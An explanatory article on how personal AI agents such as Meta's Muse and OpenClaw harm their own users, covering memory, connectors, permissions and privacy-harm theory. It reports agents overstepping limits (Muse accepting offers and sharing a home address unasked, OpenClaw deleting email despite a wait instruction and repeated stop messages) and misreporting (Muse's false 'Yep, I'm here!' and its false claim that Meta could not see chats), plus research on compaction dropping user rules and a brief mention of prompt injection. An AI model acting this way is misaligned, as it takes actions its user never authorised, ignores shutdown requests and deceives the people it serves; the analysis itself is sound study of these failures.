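# How personal AI assistants can harm their own users through the data and actions they are given

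## What a personal AI agent can reach, and what counts as direct harm to its user

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person in that person's own accounts, often without a prompt at each step. It can read its user's email, store what the user told it months ago, pay for things, and write to strangers in the user's name. Each of these abilities can also harm the user. An agent can give a home address to the wrong person, delete messages that nobody can restore, buy the wrong thing, or report a job as finished when it is not. Outsiders can obtain the data it stores, and the company that runs it may use that data for its own purposes.

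Chatbots are the older and more familiar kind of assistant. According to The Irish Times (2026), a chatbot only advises people on what to do, while people can authorise an agent to do it. When someone asks how to dispute a phone bill, a chatbot drafts a letter, which the user reads, corrects and decides whether to send. An agent with access to the user's email can find the bill, write the letter and send it. The user's review of the draft was an unintended safeguard, and it is lost unless the agent's maker replaces it.

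Two products brought such agents to a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released Muse in the United States on 8 September. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, according to figures from Meta's chief executive reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. Regular use was lower. Internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, showed just over 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million using it in some way. The 10 million figure also matters for the risk of harm, because an email account that somebody connected in September and then forgot about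 is still connected.

OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September, at first only for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. OpenAI appears not to have said how many people use Dots. Sina's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026) reports that ChatGPT as a whole has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, which gives an idea of how many people Dots could reach.

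### Memory, connectors and permissions

Memory is information about the user that the assistant keeps from one conversation and reuses in later ones. The language model itself retains nothing between conversations. The software around it saves notes or whole past chats and adds those that look relevant to a new request to the text that the model processes. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user has connected it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users can delete or correct memories, see some of the context behind an answer, and open temporary chats that neither use memory nor add to it. Muse can act on a detail that its user mentioned only once. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that recalls guests' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

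A dot also starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A program that can send email may therefore have information that the user gave to a program that could only talk, and few users will have had that in mind when they typed it.

A connector is a link that lets the assistant read from or act in another service, such as email, a bank or a marketplace. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user sets one up by signing in to the account, reviewing the access the connector requests and authorising it. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) states that apps let ChatGPT retrieve information from tools such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive and write back to them. Some connectors allow less access. The bank link described in Digital Watch's *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT* shows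 balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers, and gives no control over the account. An assistant with that link could reveal that its user is in debt but could not move their money.

Agents can also use a website without a connector, through a browser, as a person would. Muse has its own browser, and Dots can now sign in to sites with a password manager, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*. Meta says that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it, which protects the password but not the information behind the login, which the agent has to see to work.

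Memory and connectors have separate switches. According to OpenAI's help pages, turning memory off does not disconnect an app, and disconnecting an app does not automatically delete chats, saved files or memories. A user who disconnects Gmail may therefore still have a summary of a private email in the assistant's memory.

The last element is the user's permission to access certain data or take certain actions, given once or for each use. Muse's users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. They can also limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). According to OpenAI, ChatGPT has a setting for each connected account and, before some actions, shows an approval card with the app and the proposed action. In Muse, a separate program called Sentinel stands between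 the agent and the internet, and it allows an action Muse proposes, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval.

Meta wants its agent to ask before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, but not before lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step start to approve by reflex. There is some evidence for this concern. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, approved 93 percent of its permission requests, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious, and Anthropic says this rate leads to "approval fatigue". The number alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Still, designers face a difficult choice, because narrow permissions produce so many requests that people stop reading them, while broad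 permissions remove the user's check on the agent.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user tells an agent to sell an old keyboard and answer the buyer. The agent has access to their email, calendar and marketplace account. Products differ in the details, but the data would travel roughly like this:

| Step | What the agent reads | What the system stores | What goes to other people |
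|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request, plus memories that look relevant, such as a delivery address from last spring | The request, in the conversation history | Nothing |
| The agent prepares the listing | The old order confirmation in the user's email, for the model and price | A draft and working notes | Search terms, to the marketplace |
| The agent posts the listing | The marketplace account | A record of the action | Title, photo, price and town, to anyone who looks |
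| A buyer asks where to collect it | The buyer's message | The message | Nothing |
| The agent answers | The calendar, for a free evening; memory, for the address | The reply and a record of it | A time and perhaps the home address, to the buyer |
| The sale closes | The payment notice | Possibly a new memory about how the user sells things | A confirmation, to the buyer |

The request didn't mention an address, a calendar or email, but the agent used all three, mostly as its user wanted. The problem is the reply to the buyer. The home address correctly answers the buyer's question, but whether this stranger should have it now depends on details missing from the request: whether the buyer has committed to the purchase, whether the user lives alone, and whether the user would rather meet at a station. If the user has given general permission to message buyers, the agent can send the reply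 without an approval card. In a real keyboard sale, Muse disclosed its user's home address under a broad permission of this kind.

The buyer's message also carries some risk because an outsider wrote it. A hostile buyer could word it so that the agent treats part of it as an instruction, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection.

The reply can't be recalled once it is sent, and the address is now in the buyer's messages, on the marketplace's servers and in the agent's own history. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done, so its user could at least find out that it shared the address. The table leaves out another recipient, the company that runs the agent. Meta says that it does not share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and that it plans a version of Muse whose contents only the user can decrypt. Axios reported that in the version Meta launched, the company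 can use queries to its models unless users opt out.

### Two conditions, and what "loss" means

Direct harm to the user is a loss that the user bears and that comes about through data the assistant holds on them or an action it can take for them. No one has to intend the harm. The cause may be a software error, a thief, a company policy or a permission that the user gave too freely. In each case, the loss could not have reached the user without that data or access.

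On the most common philosophical account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been otherwise. If an agent is selling its user's keyboard, a buyer who collects it from the user's home will learn the address anyway, so sending it to them an hour beforehand does the user very little harm. If the agent sends the address to ten people who only asked about the price, it tells them where the user lives when they would not otherwise have known. "Otherwise" could mean having no agent, or having the same agent with narrower access, and these comparisons can give different results for the same event. Anyone who applies the test has to say which one they mean, and a formula for counterfactual harm makes that choice explicit.

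A personal AI agent can harm its user in several ways. The user loses money when the agent books the wrong flight or pays a fraudster, and is in danger if a violent former partner learns their address. The agent may delete the only copy of the user's data or give a copy to someone who should not have it. A private message that reaches an employer can damage the user's reputation. The user's legal position gets worse when the agent accepts contract terms for them, or when a stored conversation is used in court. The think tank New America gives the example of an agent that submits an outdated medical record and so disqualifies its user from public benefits, without any explanation. Distress over a leak can also damage the user's mental health. The least visible harm is the loss of control over one's own choices. A company that holds years of a user's confidences can use them to steer what that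 user buys, and the user may never notice.

Much of this list follows *Privacy Harms*, by the law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove (2022). The paper sorts the injuries that misuse of personal information can cause into seven categories: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Physical harm corresponds to this list's entry on safety, and autonomy harm to its entry on control over one's choices. The economic, reputational and psychological categories carry over almost unchanged. Loss of data and damage to one's legal position need separate entries because an agent can delete a photo archive or agree to a contract, which a typology of privacy harms didn't need to cover. Discrimination and damaged relationships fit less neatly. If an insurer charges someone more after seeing leaked health data, the person loses money, but listing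 the harm only as a financial loss leaves out the discrimination.

The typology grew out of American case law, and *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) points to empirical research in which people experience privacy harms very differently from how the legal categories describe them. Anyone who uses the typology as a checklist may therefore find that a harm a user describes fits none of its seven categories.

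### Four borderline cases

Bad advice counts as direct harm only if the assistant used the user's personal data or took an action. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps, the assistant hallucinates (states something false as fact), and the user falls ill. The harm may be serious, but it isn't direct, because the assistant used no personal data and took no action, and a misprinted cookbook could have caused the same illness. If the assistant instead finds an old prescription in its memory and confirms a dose that the doctor has since lowered, the harm is direct because the error comes from data the assistant holds about the user.

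An agent that reads a user's messages can also harm the user's friends. Suppose it reads a group chat to plan a trip and, in a note to another guest, mentions that one of the friends has lost her job. However bad this is for her, it falls outside direct harm because the user isn't the one harmed. But if the friend then stops speaking to the user, the user is also harmed by a message the agent sent in their name.

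The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy helps explain what went wrong in that message. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later work, she argued that privacy differs from secrecy, and that sharing information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which a person gave it. Whether it fits depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make the sharing improper. The friend told the group about her job on the understanding that the information would stay there, and the agent shared it with someone outside the group.

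The same test applies to the user's own data. An agent may properly give a courier the user's home address for a delivery, but not show it to everyone who clicks on a listing. Current products mostly sort permissions by service and type of action (read mail, send mail), whereas the norms depend on who receives the information and why. An agent can therefore stay within every permission its user has granted and still send something the user would never have sent. Contextual integrity does not measure the damage, however. Some improper flows harm nobody, so finding out whether the user has lost something still requires asking how they would have fared otherwise.

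A user can also fear misuse that hasn't happened. Suppose someone who has talked to an assistant about a coming divorce learns that staff at the company might be able to read those conversations, and loses sleep over it, though nobody has opened them. *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, by the law professor Ryan Calo (2011), gives grounds for counting this as harm. It divides privacy harm into two categories. Subjective harm is "the unwanted perception of observation", which covers anxiety, embarrassment and fear in someone who believes that others are watching. Objective harm is "the unanticipated or coerced use of information concerning a person against that ...". In an interview with Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Calo compared subjective harm to assault, which in law is the apprehension of a blow, and objective harm to battery, which is the blow itself. Subjective harm doesn't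 require actual observation, according to a passage from Calo's essay that the privacy blog PogoWasRight quotes.

On that view, the sleepless user has suffered direct harm to their mental health through data that the assistant holds. Someone who has never used an assistant but dreads the technology in general has not suffered direct harm, because no assistant holds data on them. A user who wrongly believes that a read-only bank connector can empty their account is a harder case. Their distress is real and concerns a real connection, so it meets the definition, although a clear explanation would relieve it better than cutting off access would.

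Some direct harms fall outside Calo's categories because they are not privacy harms. If an agent deletes its user's inbox by mistake, the user loses their mail, even though nobody has watched them or used information against them.

People disagree most about exposure that nobody exploits. If the keyboard's buyer has the user's address and never does anything with it, the user has still lost something, if only a little, because a stranger has the address for good and the user now depends on that stranger's restraint. But if a faulty setting leaves a user's conversations open on the web for a week, and an engineer fixes it before anyone looks, the objection is that the user is no worse off and so has not been harmed. Calo's distinction between harm and violation allows for this, as Blackman noted in *Fantastic New Privacy Article* (2010), because either can occur without the other. American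 courts have tended to go further. Solove (2014) wrote in *Privacy and Data Security Harms* that when a company breaks its own privacy policy and improperly shares a customer's data, most courts find no harm, even if the company was reckless. Legal systems differ in what their courts accept as damage.

Solove and Citron replied to this way of thinking in *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), arguing that courts should recognise the risk and anxiety a data breach creates as injuries. Part of their reply needs no new theory of harm. People who learn that their data was exposed change their passwords, freeze their credit, watch their bank statements for a year and, in the worst cases, move house. All this takes time and money whether or not anyone ever misuses the data. These losses are direct harm by the ordinary test, because they leave people worse off than they would have been and reach them through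 the data.

In the remaining case, nobody looked at the exposed data and the user never found out. Here the objection is right, and no direct harm took place. But a person deciding whether to connect their email cannot know which outcome they will get, so the risk has to count in that decision even if it later comes to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a one in ten thousand chance of leaking its user's address to someone dangerous. Among 10 million users, this would happen to about a thousand. The rest would not be harmed by it, though they all took the same risk.

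## Meta's Muse and the home address: disclosure under a broad permission

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard for sale on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Meta's Muse deal with the buyers. Within a day, a stranger came to his home late at night to collect the keyboard while Robb was out. Grantham-Philips (2026) interviewed Robb and reported the incident for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

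### How the address reached a stranger

Together with the account by the security firm Malwarebytes' writer Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, the interview gives this sequence:

1. Robb entered his home address on Marketplace as the pickup location.
2. He connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, gave it "always allow" permissions and approved automatic replies to buyers.
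3. A buyer made an offer. Muse negotiated and accepted without asking Robb.
4. The buyer asked for the address. Muse sent it and arranged a pickup.
5. When the buyer arrived, Muse wrote from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!"

Robb did not know about the last three steps while they were happening. The sale fell through, and he and the buyer later made amends. Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

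Nobody attacked the system. Muse had the address because Robb had put it there for buyers, and it could send the address because he had let it answer them. He had assumed that it would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived. Arntz warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. Muse is meant to ask before sending an email or making a purchase, but a Marketplace reply is neither, and a permission that covers replies covers both "yes, still available" and a message containing a home address.

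A person who sells a keyboard without an assistant has to decide whether the price is good enough, whether to give this buyer the address, and when to be at home. Each decision is also a chance to reconsider the one before, so a seller who dislikes a buyer's tone can still back out by saying the keyboard has been sold. By choosing "Always allow", Robb made all of these decisions at once, before there was a buyer to judge.

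Marketplace sellers do give their addresses to buyers, so in Nissenbaum's terms the recipient and the type of information were both plausible. But sharing the address was conditional on the seller having agreed to the sale, and Muse met that condition by itself when it accepted the offer.

Whoever bought the keyboard would have learned the address anyway, so Robb mainly lost the choice of who got it and when. The false message made matters worse, because a stranger who is told that the seller is in and then finds nobody there learns that the home is empty. The result for Robb was a lost sale and some embarrassment, but he told the Associated Press that it could have gone far worse at "someone more vulnerable's house".

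Muse also apparently suggested to a buyer of another item that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to Grantham-Philips and said no more about it. Robb's post, quoted in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, complained that Muse had "told people my address and agreed a lowball price". A narrower permission would have prevented Muse from sharing the address, but the price error needs a different remedy. Muse had already departed from an instruction on price, so a second one might not have helped. Ordinary software around the model could enforce the limit, because checking an offer against a minimum takes no judgement.

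Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, although he would consider using it again. Disconnecting it does not undo the access it already had. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that an agent connected to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has read.

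It was natural for Robb to assume that Muse would check with him, and the product's name may encourage that assumption. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, by the American privacy organisation EPIC, warns that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest a duty to work in the user's best interest. Meta says on a help page for users that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions".

### Bank balances that may have belonged to nobody

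Robb's address was real, but two months after Muse's launch, Meta employees were worrying about messages whose details might not be real. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which drew on internal company posts, describes one employee who used Muse for weather and tide information for fishing. In early November, Muse added, unprompted, that his Capital One balance was $2,722.58 and his Charles Schwab balance was $5,899.57. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and he feared it was sending him somebody else's balances.

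Colleagues described messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't sought and orders they hadn't placed. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, also reports a question about parental control over a child's data and a conversation about picking up a coffee table. The coffee table conversation raised concern about a "possible cross-account context leak", in which text from one person's account appears in another's. Such a leak would be worse than what happened to Robb, because no permission setting protects a user whose data the system confuses with a stranger's.

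Meta said the out-of-context messages were hallucinations. A member of its Superintelligence team told colleagues that Muse appeared to be hallucinating because of built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. The hallucinations leaned towards "the most uncomfortable topics", he wrote, such as finances and safety, and some users had received updates on Bitcoin balances. A Meta spokesperson added that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that the tests are meant to produce this kind of feedback.

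The explanation is believable. If software prompts a language model to start a helpful conversation and gives it nothing to report, the model may produce something that only resembles a helpful report. The exact cents don't point to a leak, because a model can generate $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. But only Meta could check the explanation, by searching the data that Muse holds for an account with those balances. The employee who received the message, like everyone else, has to rely on Meta's word.

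If Meta is right, the employee did not see a stranger's savings on his phone, and the most serious suspicion is unfounded. He was still frightened, because a system that was sending him other people's balances might also have been sending them his messages. Calo would call this fear a subjective harm, and it concerned data that Muse really held about him.

An invented balance can also cost a user money. The employee saw at once that something was wrong because he had never connected a bank. A user who had connected one would get no such warning, and might pay the rent from an account that held half of what Muse had reported. This would be direct harm even though Muse invented the figure. The loss would depend on the access the user had given, since hardly anyone would believe a balance from a chatbot that could not see the account.

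Invented messages also make real leaks harder to spot. After seeing a few made-up balances, users learn to ignore them, and support staff learn to classify the complaints as hallucinations. If Muse did mix up two accounts, the first reports would look just like the ones from November.

### The Signal reminder and the Mac notifications

Hallucination doesn't explain every post. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service. She called it "an extreme privacy violation" and was sure she had not given Muse access to other apps.

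This kind of encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones. The receiving phone then decrypts the message and may show it in a notification, which any app with permission to read notifications can read. A colleague who had received unsolicited chats related to apps he had not connected discovered that Muse had this permission by default on Android phones. Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that Android users must opt in to notification access and that the option is not specific to Muse. The employees' test versions might explain why the two accounts conflict, but Meta has not said so in the statements that Reuters and Ma report.

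A similar dispute had already arisen over Muse on the Mac. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse was monitoring notifications on his computer, including those from Apple's Messages app, without permission for that specific access. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in" and that users have to turn on both an Apple security setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had turned on neither, Grantham-Philips reported.

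Both may be right, because Meta later told Reuters about another set of permissions on the Mac, for accessibility and screen recording, which the user has to confirm twice. A program that can record the screen can capture the notifications that appear there, even without access to the message files. If that is what happened, Aten did opt in, but to a permission that isn't labelled as giving access to messages. "Opt-in" is a weak defence when the user cannot tell from the request what the agent will be able to read.

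Users may also not know that people are involved. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* that contractors had quietly placed some of the calls made through Muse, and that Meta's staff had raised privacy concerns. Someone who would let software phone a clinic about a test result may not want a contractor to do it, but a request to "make a call" doesn't distinguish between them.

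### A suit over disabled business pages

Joe Thomas, who runs an epoxy countertop business in South Carolina, alleges a quantifiable loss. Bot Mutiny's *South Carolina Man Sues Meta After Facebook Pages Were Disabled* (2026) summarises the case from reporting by the technology site 404 Media. Thomas had let Muse run parts of his business, including making AI-generated videos and posting them on its Facebook pages. In November Meta disabled the pages because, according to 404 Media, its content moderation suspected that the agent was a hacker.

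Thomas does all his marketing through Facebook advertisements, and he says new enquiries stopped while the pages were down. His suit in Oconee County Court alleges at least $25,000 in lost work and seeks $75,000 in damages. No court had confirmed these allegations when Bot Mutiny reported them on 18 November, and 404 Media's article included no comment from Meta on the suit.

According to Thomas, Muse pushed him to sue and filed the suit itself, although he signed the paperwork. It also contacted lawyers, the FBI and the office of Senator Tim Scott. After Scott's office became involved, someone at Meta contacted Thomas, and he soon got his accounts back. If his story is accurate, Muse helped end the outage that its presence had triggered.

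404 Media's reporter thinks Meta probably would not have suspended the account if Thomas had not connected it to Muse. If so, the loss is a direct harm, even though Muse disclosed nothing and may have made no mistake. The harm came from another program's reaction to Muse, and Meta ran both. Users can expect similar reactions elsewhere, since Ma reports that JPMorgan Chase will not allow agents to access customers' accounts and act for them, and that Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. A user who signs an agent in to a service that tries to keep agents out may put the account at risk.

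Muse had also told Thomas that Meta could no longer see their conversations, but 404 Media's reporter told him that this was untrue. The claim would be true only of the encrypted version that Meta plans to release. A user who believes such a claim may confide things he would otherwise have kept from the company.

### How well people use permissions

Research suggests that most people would have handled the request no better than Robb did. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, choosing whether to always share it, share it this time and be asked again, refuse this time and be asked again, or never share it. Five of the questions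 included data that the task did not need, and every question came with a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

No participant set every permission correctly, sharing what the task needed and withholding the rest. Only 18.7 percent chose correctly for at least nine in ten types of data. Oversharing was much more common than undersharing, and 97 percent of participants overshared at least once. They were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive, and withheld their social security number in about 46 percent of cases even though the task required it.

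The researchers also asked participants which data they thought a task needed. Adding up the "always" and "this time" answers gives the following rates of agreement:

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Agreed to share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

In the study by Wu and colleagues, people who wrongly thought that a task needed the data shared it almost as readily as when the task did need it. Even those who could see that the task didn't need the data agreed to share it more than a third of the time. These rates don't transfer directly to Claude Code, because programmers reviewing commands are a different group from survey participants. But they are evidence against assuming that the 93 percent approval rate among Claude Code users means that people approve the harmless requests and stop the rest.

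The study could overstate or understate how careless real users are. Participants shared imaginary data and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful. But the researchers first asked them about privacy and then warned them repeatedly, so they were probably more alert than a person at home who wants to get rid of a keyboard.

### Letting software predict the answer

If people answer badly and tire of being asked, a program could answer for them. Wu and colleagues built one that combines two methods. A language model predicts a user's next decision from their earlier ones and from details such as age, education and trust in AI. The second method finds people who made similar choices and uses their decisions to make a prediction, as film recommendation systems do. In a test on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants, the combination predicted 85.1 percent correctly.

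That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always said yes would have been right 69 percent of the time. Participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of those decisions. With no record of the user's earlier choices, the researchers' program scored 66.9 percent, slightly worse than always saying yes. Its accuracy rose to 77.7 percent when it was given the user's decisions from one to four earlier queries.

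The more serious mistake is sharing what the user wanted to withhold. The full program did this in 15.2 percent of the cases where the participant had refused. Letting it act only when it was confident raised its accuracy to 94.4 percent but left 74 percent of the decisions to the user. Results also varied widely between people. The program never shared anything against the wishes of 37 percent of users, but its predictions were about as accurate as a coin toss for one participant, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

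A more basic limit is that the researchers tested the program using only the answers "always share" and "never share". On average, in more than half of their answers, participants wanted the assistant to ask again. The program therefore predicts well where people have already made up their minds. Robb hadn't done so with his address, which he was willing to give to a buyer only after agreeing to the sale. A program that learns from users' choices will also be no more careful than they are, which is a problem if nearly all of them overshare.

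The results support a modest use of prediction. An assistant could settle routine questions on which people mostly agree, such as whether a music app may see what its user listens to. Wu and colleagues suggest excluding the types of data on which people disagree most, including account credentials, passport documents and bank details. The assistant would keep asking the user about these.

### Asking about the message, and limiting access on the computer

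In October 2026, Google Research published a report on agent privacy, co-written by Nissenbaum. According to The Korea Daily's *Agent AI Security* (2026), the report recommends giving agents only the information and permissions that a task requires, and asking users to confirm before an agent sends sensitive data. The second rule would have been enough in Robb's case. A prompt that appeared only when a message contained his home address would have interrupted him once, and he could have decided whether to share it with that particular buyer. This would have been much less tiring than approving every reply, and much safer than letting the agent send them all without approval. Whether the convenience of "always allow" is ever worth the risk depends on what the agent can access and who its user is.

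However, a user who confirms messages one at a time has little chance of noticing what they reveal together. The Google report gives the example of an assistant that tells a restaurant about its user's dietary restrictions and a pharmacy about their medication schedule. Each message is proper, and a sensible user would approve both. But anyone who sees both may be able to work out the user's illness, which the assistant never mentioned.

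Arntz recommends settings that take the recipient into account, since "anyone who messages me" is a very different group from "people I approve". He also advises people who only want help writing replies to leave automatic sending off, and suggests meeting in a public place for sales. Using a public meeting place may be the most reliable of these measures, since an agent cannot disclose an address it doesn't have.

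All of these safeguards rely on the agent's maker to build them and on the agent to respect them. The maker of the operating system can set limits from outside the agent. On 2 October Apple announced new controls for the Mac, in response to agents that access mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding". It warned that the risks of such access would "grow substantially" as agents became more capable. Apple named no company, but Grantham-Philips observed that its announcement came after Aten's report about Muse.

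Controls of this kind suit the problem Aten described, in which a user grants one permission and the agent can then see something else. If the operating system asked specifically about messages, the user and Meta would both have little doubt about what the user had agreed to. These controls would not have helped Robb, because Muse runs on a computer in the cloud and took his address from a profile on Meta's own service, so the data never had to pass through a Mac.

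## The deleted inbox: an agent that acts against its user's instructions

Matt Robb only assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer, but Summer Yue told her agent to wait for her approval, and it still deleted her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their email, calendars and other services. Hers ran on a Mac mini, a small desktop computer.

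### What happened to Yue's email

Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked. She then gave it her real inbox. She wrote on X that she had asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced her posts on his blog (Willison (2026)).

A screenshot of the chat shows the agent searching Yue's Gmail account and running deletion commands, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes there.

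Readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw has a hard-coded stop command, the plain message "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If they are right, her longer messages probably didn't match it and reached the model as ordinary text. An emergency stop should not depend on exact wording, because people in a panic don't choose their words carefully.

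Accounts of the damage differ. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message in which the agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". If the message is accurate, Yue could probably have recovered the emails, because archiving only removes them from the inbox and Gmail keeps trashed emails for 30 days. None of these accounts reports whether she did.

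Yue blamed context compaction, in which an agent condenses its working text when there is too much of it. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction as a result. She was less sure why it then started deleting emails, since she had only asked for suggestions. When another user suspected that her configuration files told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had removed every such instruction she could find. Maybe she had missed one, she added, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet", as Windows Central reports.

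Yue also called it a "rookie mistake". That seems too harsh, because careful people test a tool on something small first. But a small inbox doesn't fill the agent's working text, so weeks of success on it couldn't show what would happen when a large one did. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports Crawford's warning about companies that blame such failures on the algorithm. Yue blamed herself, which spared OpenClaw's developers much of the questioning about who was responsible.

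### How an instruction disappears

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's context window has to hold the user's messages, the model's replies and everything its tools return, so every email the agent reads takes up space. Before the window overflows, the agent's software has a model summarise the session so far and replaces the history with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. A full copy of the history may still exist on the computer, but the model doesn't work from it.

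Yue's request contained a task (go through this inbox) and a condition (wait for me). A summary must include the task for the agent to continue, but it can omit the condition and still look like a complete account of the work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the incident with an agent running on OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the agent tools to list, read and delete email, asked it to suggest deletions and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once each session exceeded 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the researchers compacted it and sent a short message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent never deleted email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

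The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). The word "continue" may have caused some of the deletions, because a model can take it as approval when no rule in its context contradicts it. But the result is no less worrying for that, since real users often say "continue".

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) isolated the effect of the missing rule. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke the rule when the full conversation was in view, but after the conversation was compacted into a summary, they broke it in 30 percent of cases. One model broke the rule 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted it, and never did when the rule was restored to the same summary.

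Chen also had models work from each other's summaries. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of cases when it used its own summary and in 53 percent when it used one by DeepSeek's model. Whether an agent follows the rules may therefore depend on a summary its user never sees. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which probably raised the rates. Violations rose from 7 to 28 percent as the word limit fell from 300 to 15.

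Summaries of longer sessions also tend to keep a smaller share of users' rules. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, summaries of sessions of about 10,000 tokens kept roughly 90 percent of the rules. At 100,000 tokens, the average across all their settings and summarising methods was 17 percent. Rules near the end of a session usually survived better than rules at the start. Yue gave her rule before the agent had read the mail, which is a natural time to give it, but rules given that early were usually less likely to survive.

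Stronger models lose fewer rules, but they still lose some. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from early 2026 on long programming tasks under three rules against cheating. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules. GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The losses also built up, since each new summary starts from the last one and nothing restores a lost rule. Across the models, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth.

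The same researchers examined 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and an agent. The next summary preserved 81 percent of them. It dropped only 6 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36 percent of those about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. A plausible reason is that the half-finished program on the disk still shows what the user wants built, whereas a request not to touch something usually exists only in the conversation. This is a problem for users of personal agents, because most of the instructions that protect them are of that kind, such as not to send, buy or delete anything until the user approves.

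### A rule in words and a limit in software

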